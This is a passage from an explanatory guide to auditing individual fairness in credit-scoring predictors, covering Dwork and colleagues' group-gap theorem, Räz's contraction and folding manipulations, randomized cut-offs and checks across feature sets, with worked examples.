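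One half of the proof limits the difference between the groups' average chances. Suppose the lender compares applicants by the earlier loan, and we pair Ana with Dee, Cem with Eli and Ben with Fay. The distances are 0, 0 and 1. Two paired applicants' chances differ by at most the distance between them, so the groups' average chances differ by at most (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3. Every such pairing gives a valid limit, and the pairing with the smallest total distance gives the lowest. Dwork and colleagues use linear programming to prove the other half, that some permitted predictor always reaches the lowest limit. For the six applicants and the discrete metric, we can specify such a predictor directly.

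| Features compared | Largest permitted gap | A predictor that attains it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | approve everybody |
| Earlier loan | 1/3 | approve Ana, Ben and Dee |
| Earlier loan, income | 2/3 | approve Ana and Ben |
| Application number | 1 | approve Ana, Ben and Cem |

A graded metric can lower the limit. If the distance is the average of the differences in loan and income, Ana and Dee are 0.5 apart, Ben and Eli are 1 apart, and Cem and Fay are 0 apart. The largest gap is then (0.5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/2, instead of 2/3. The lender reaches this gap by approving Ana and Ben, approving Dee with probability 1/2, and refusing the rest.

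The auditor can meet the condition that distances be at most 1 by replacing every larger distance with 1. This doesn't change what IF permits, because two people's chances of approval can't differ by more than 1. The theorem also assumes the triangle inequality, which distances collected from people's judgements may violate. If Ana is 0.1 from Ben and Ben is 0.1 from Dee, IF lets Ana's and Dee's chances differ by at most 0.2, even if somebody has rated them 1 apart. When the inequality fails, the earthmover distance may overstate the gap that IF permits.

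*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) summarises the theorem as saying that individual fairness implies group fairness if and only if the distance between the groups is small. This is correct about what IF guarantees, but a particular predictor can still treat distant groups equally. For example, a lender who approves everybody has a gap of 0 with any features. The auditor should therefore calculate the actual gap too. A lender who compares people by loan and income but approves everyone who repaid has a gap of 1/3, half of what IF allows.

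A hostile lender can exploit a large permitted gap. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a minority makes up 10 per cent of the population, and 90 per cent of its members have low credit scores. An equal number of people from the majority also have low scores. An advertiser who dislikes the minority can show everyone with a low score a message designed to drive them away. This repels 90 per cent of the minority but only 10 per cent of the majority, and it satisfies IF because all low scorers get the same message.

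### Look for manipulated scores

Räz shows that a predictor can be manipulated without changing the features or the metric. He takes scores that satisfy IF, measures the difference between two scores by subtraction, and changes the scores without increasing any of these differences. The new scores therefore also satisfy IF.

Suppose the manipulator targets scores from 0.5 to 0.6. A *local contraction* gives everyone in that range a score of 0.5 and subtracts 0.1 from every higher score. A *folding map* reverses the order of scores in that range by changing each score x to 1 − x, and subtracts 0.2 from every higher score. Both leave scores below 0.5 unchanged.

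| Original score | After contraction | After folding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Neither contraction nor folding ever increases the difference between two scores. For each step of 0.01 along the original scale, the contracted score moves by at most 0.01 and the folded score moves by exactly 0.01, up or down. These steps can't add up to more than the original difference. For example, scores of 0.52 and 0.62 start 0.10 apart, but are 0.02 apart after contraction and 0.06 apart after folding.

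Whether one group loses more depends on where its members' scores lie. Suppose the lender scores 100 applicants from each group.

| Original scores | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 40 |
| Spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.6 | 10 | 40 |
| Below 0.5 | 50, averaging 0.4 | 20, averaging 0.175 |

Both groups start with an average score of 0.575. In a contraction, everyone above the range loses 0.1 and people inside it lose 0.05 on average. Group b's average therefore falls by 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.06, and group a's by 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.045. Folding doubles both losses and the difference between them.

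Räz proves that group b loses at least as much as group a if both have the same share of members above the range and group b is at least as dense as group a at every score within it. Without equal shares, group a can lose more. If 60 instead of 40 members of group a had scored 0.8, group a would have lost 0.065 on average from contraction, which is more than group b lost.

The manipulations also change how people are ordered within each group. If all the scores in the range are different, contraction ties 780 pairs of people in group b and 45 in group a. Folding reverses the order of all these pairs. Räz compares the result to the practice, described by Dwork and colleagues, of choosing a group's weaker candidates and later citing their failures as evidence against the group.

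An auditor who can obtain the scores from before the last processing step should plot the final scores against them. A flat stretch suggests a contraction, and a falling stretch suggests folding. If the earlier scores are unavailable, repayment records may help. In a folded range, people with higher final scores will repay less often, provided the earlier scores predicted repayment.

Räz suggests that a contraction could arise without malice, when somebody normalises scores or sorts people into risk bands. But ordinary bands usually violate IF. If a lender rounds scores down to the nearest tenth, 0.599 becomes 0.5 and 0.601 becomes 0.6, so two nearly identical applicants end up 0.1 apart.

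Two things limit a manipulator. Both maps also hurt group a, so they don't suit someone who wants to spare it, especially if the groups have similar scores. The new scores also still satisfy IF, so Dwork and colleagues' theorem still caps the gap between the groups' averages. With the discrete metric on the earlier loan alone, folding could not widen the gap between Ana's group and Dee's beyond 1/3.

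### Check the decisions as well as the scores

Suppose the lender approves everybody with a score of at least 0.5.

| Version | Average score, a | Average score, b | Approved, a | Approved, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.575 | 0.575 | 50 | 80 |
| Contracted | 0.530 | 0.515 | 50 | 80 |
| Folded | 0.485 | 0.455 | 40 | 40 |

Folding takes loans away from 40 people in group b and 10 in group a. It breaks statistical parity in average scores but creates it in approval rates. An auditor who looked only at the final approval rates would think the folded version was the fairest of the three, so the comparison with the original decisions matters too.

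A cut-off at 0.5 can also give different decisions to two similar applicants with scores of 0.49 and 0.51. The auditor should therefore recompute the inequality for the decisions, which are what matter to the applicants, because a predictor that passes on scores can still fail on decisions.

One remedy is to draw a single cut-off at random between 0 and 1 and apply it to everybody. The two applicants get different decisions only if the cut-off falls between their scores, which happens with probability 0.02. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that no other way of turning probabilities into yes-or-no rules preserves fairness better. If the lender draws a separate cut-off for each applicant, the two get different decisions about half the time. The usual inequality does not distinguish between these methods, because each applicant's chance of approval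 is the same under both. Wu and colleagues use a stricter condition that limits how often two similar people get different decisions.

The shared cut-off makes the number of approvals less predictable. If 100 applicants all have a score of 0.5, it approves all of them or none, while separate cut-offs would usually approve between 40 and 60. Wu and colleagues offer a compromise in which similar people are likely to share a cut-off and dissimilar people are not. It keeps the number of approvals fairly stable and loosens the fairness limit only modestly. If a lender draws one cut-off and keeps it all year, the procedure is fair before the draw, but afterwards applicants on either side of the cut-off have the same complaint as under any fixed one.

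Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, study people who can make an effort to improve their features before the decision. A fixed cut-off separates people who can barely reach it from people who narrowly cannot. Zuo and Khalili replace it with a random cut-off and limit the probability that it falls within any small range. On simulated applicants based on American credit scores, the largest ratio of the difference between two people's decisions to the distance between them fell from 4.42 to 0.10 under the tightest limit. The 4.42 understates the problem, because the ratio for a fixed cut-off would grow without limit with more applicants near it. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On law school data, even the mildest limit reduced the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.587.

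Treating neighbours more similarly did not narrow the gap in approval rates between black and white applicants in the credit data, which stayed at about 0.355 throughout.

### Repeat the checks with other features

The lender's decisions may pass the test only because of one particular feature. The auditor can identify that feature by testing the same decisions against several feature spaces. This example uses the discrete metric for each test.

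| Applicants approved | Earlier loan | Earlier loan, income | Earlier loan, income, group | Application number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Dee | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Ana, Ben | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Ana, Ben, Cem | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Ana | fail | fail | fail | pass |

The lender who approves only Ana and Ben passes only if income is on the list, and so has to defend including it. The lender who also approves Cem needs the group on the list to pass, and no lender should need the application number there.

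The auditor should remove features in combination as well as one at a time, because removing income alone changes nothing when the list also contains the earlier loan and the group. If the metric is graded, she must also recompute all the distances.

When a predictor fails under a coarser list of features, the failing pairs show who is harmed by the use of the extra feature. Suppose the lender approves Ana, Ben and Cem, and the auditor compares applicants by loan and income. Eli and Fay can both point to Cem, who has the same description and got a loan. Ben-David and colleagues suggest counting the people who have such evidence and comparing the counts between groups. Here the count is two in group b and none in group a. Counting these people requires specifying which decision is better, which the original inequality does not do. Dee, who repaid, is not counted because nobody shares her description.

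Another of their measures, the smallest number of decisions that the lender would have to change, makes the problem look less serious. It equals one, because refusing Cem removes both violations. But refusing Cem doesn't help Eli or Fay, and it makes Cem worse off. An auditor who reports only this number might encourage the lender to improve its record by changing as few decisions as possible.

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to which. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that this information is often missing, because the law restricts its collection or people prefer not to give it. Auditors can estimate membership from other features, but a poor estimate can make the gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is. Individual fairness doesn't require group labels, which makes it attractive when they are unavailable. However,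 Wang and colleagues warn that enforcing it alone may leave disparities between groups in place or make them worse.

### Preserve order and distance

Räz recommends requiring predictors to preserve more than IF does, such as people's order. Preserving order rules out folding, where someone whose original score was 0.58 could object to ranking below someone who had 0.52. It does not rule out contraction, which creates ties without reversing anyone's order. Räz therefore considers contraction potentially more troublesome than folding, although the gaps it produces are smaller.

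To rule out contraction, the lender would have to keep differences from shrinking as well as from growing. The only changes to a scale that preserve every difference are shifting all the scores by the same amount and reversing the whole scale. Preserving order excludes the reversal, and fixing the average score excludes the shift. Together, these conditions would prevent tampering by allowing no change to the original scores, so any prejudice already in them would also remain.

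### Add a group condition

A limit on the gap between groups catches some manipulations that IF misses, and Räz recommends combining the two. How much the limit constrains the predictor depends on how different the groups are. If the lender compares applicants by the earlier loan, exact parity forces a constant predictor, as shown earlier. With a tolerance of 0.1, the chances for those who repaid and those who did not may differ by up to 0.3, because the gap between the groups is a third of that difference. For example, the lender could offer 0.8 to those who repaid and 0.5 to those who did not.

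Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a general argument for the conflict. They claim that if a finished model's predictions differ between groups, changing them to achieve parity requires treating people differently by group, so two people with the same features and the same original prediction will get different results. This claim is too strong, since giving everyone the same prediction achieves parity without looking at groups. But a lender who wants useful predictions does face the conflict whenever the metric ignores the group.

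Dwork and colleagues propose keeping parity and relaxing IF only between groups. They match each member of one group to members of the other so that the total distance is as small as possible, then give each person the average treatment of their matches. Suppose the lender compares people by the earlier loan and would approve Ana and Ben, who repaid, but not Cem. Dee is matched to Ana and Ben, so she gets a loan. Eli and Fay must be treated alike, so each is matched half to Ana and Ben and half to Cem, and gets an even chance. Both groups then have an approval rate of 2/3, and IF holds within each. But Cem can complain that he has no chance of a loan despite having the same record as Eli and Fay.

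*Matching Code and Law* (2017) argues against making one group's results the standard for everyone and proposes moving all groups' scores to a distribution in between. If one group's scores are 90, 60 and 30 and the other's are 70, 40 and 10, both become 80, 50 and 20. People keep their order within their own group, but someone who had 40 now has the same score as someone who had 60.

The type of difference between groups may matter as well as its size. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* reports an experiment in which Zhou applied a method for removing group disparities to the Adult census data. Individual fairness was more likely to worsen when the groups differed in their averages than in their spread.

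When a predictor is said to satisfy both individual and group fairness, its features need the same scrutiny as those of any other predictor said to satisfy IF. Zuo and Khalili add a parity condition to their random cut-offs and use separate rules for black and white applicants. On the credit data, the gap in approval rates fell to 0.05 and the F1 score to 0.756, while the largest ratio of the difference in two applicants' decisions to the distance between them stayed at 1. But their distance includes race, coded as 0 or 1. Two applicants with the same credit score but different races are therefore 1 apart, and a ratio of 1 lets their chances of approval differ by any amount. If the distance had ignored race, the separate rules would have violated IF wherever they gave such a pair different chances.

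Benítez-Peña and colleagues find little guidance on how much of one kind of fairness to give up for the other. Most of the methods they review also need complete information about group membership during training.

### Räz's "Leibniz fairness"

In the 2022 preprint of his paper, Räz proposes a far stronger remedy, which the journal version omits. For each person in a given set, somebody decides the exact probability distribution over predictions that the person should get, taking into account their features, group, merit and any relevant moral principles. For the six applicants and a yes-or-no decision, this means setting six probabilities of approval. Räz calls the result Leibniz fair, after Leibniz's view that ours is the best of all possible worlds. He compares it to a one-time pad, an encryption method that is unbreakable but cumbersome.

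Since every distribution is fixed, nobody can contract or fold the scores, and any gap between groups is there by choice. A lender that draws decisions at random can still choose how the draws depend on one another, because fixing each person's chance leaves that open, as the earlier lottery with a single coin showed.

Räz also acknowledges that the proposal is not a formal test of whether a given predictor is fair and does not cover new people. If a seventh person applies, the work must be redone, because the newcomer may change how the other six should be treated. IF is much more practical in this respect, since a metric chosen once also applies to later applicants. Räz intends Leibniz fairness as an ideal for developing workable measures and assessing whether departures from it are justified.

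An auditor could still use the idea on a small scale. She might ask several people to write down a fair chance of approval for each of thirty real files before they see the lender's predictions. She could then ask about the cases where the predictions differ widely from their answers, including applicants like Dee, whom a pairwise check may never cover.
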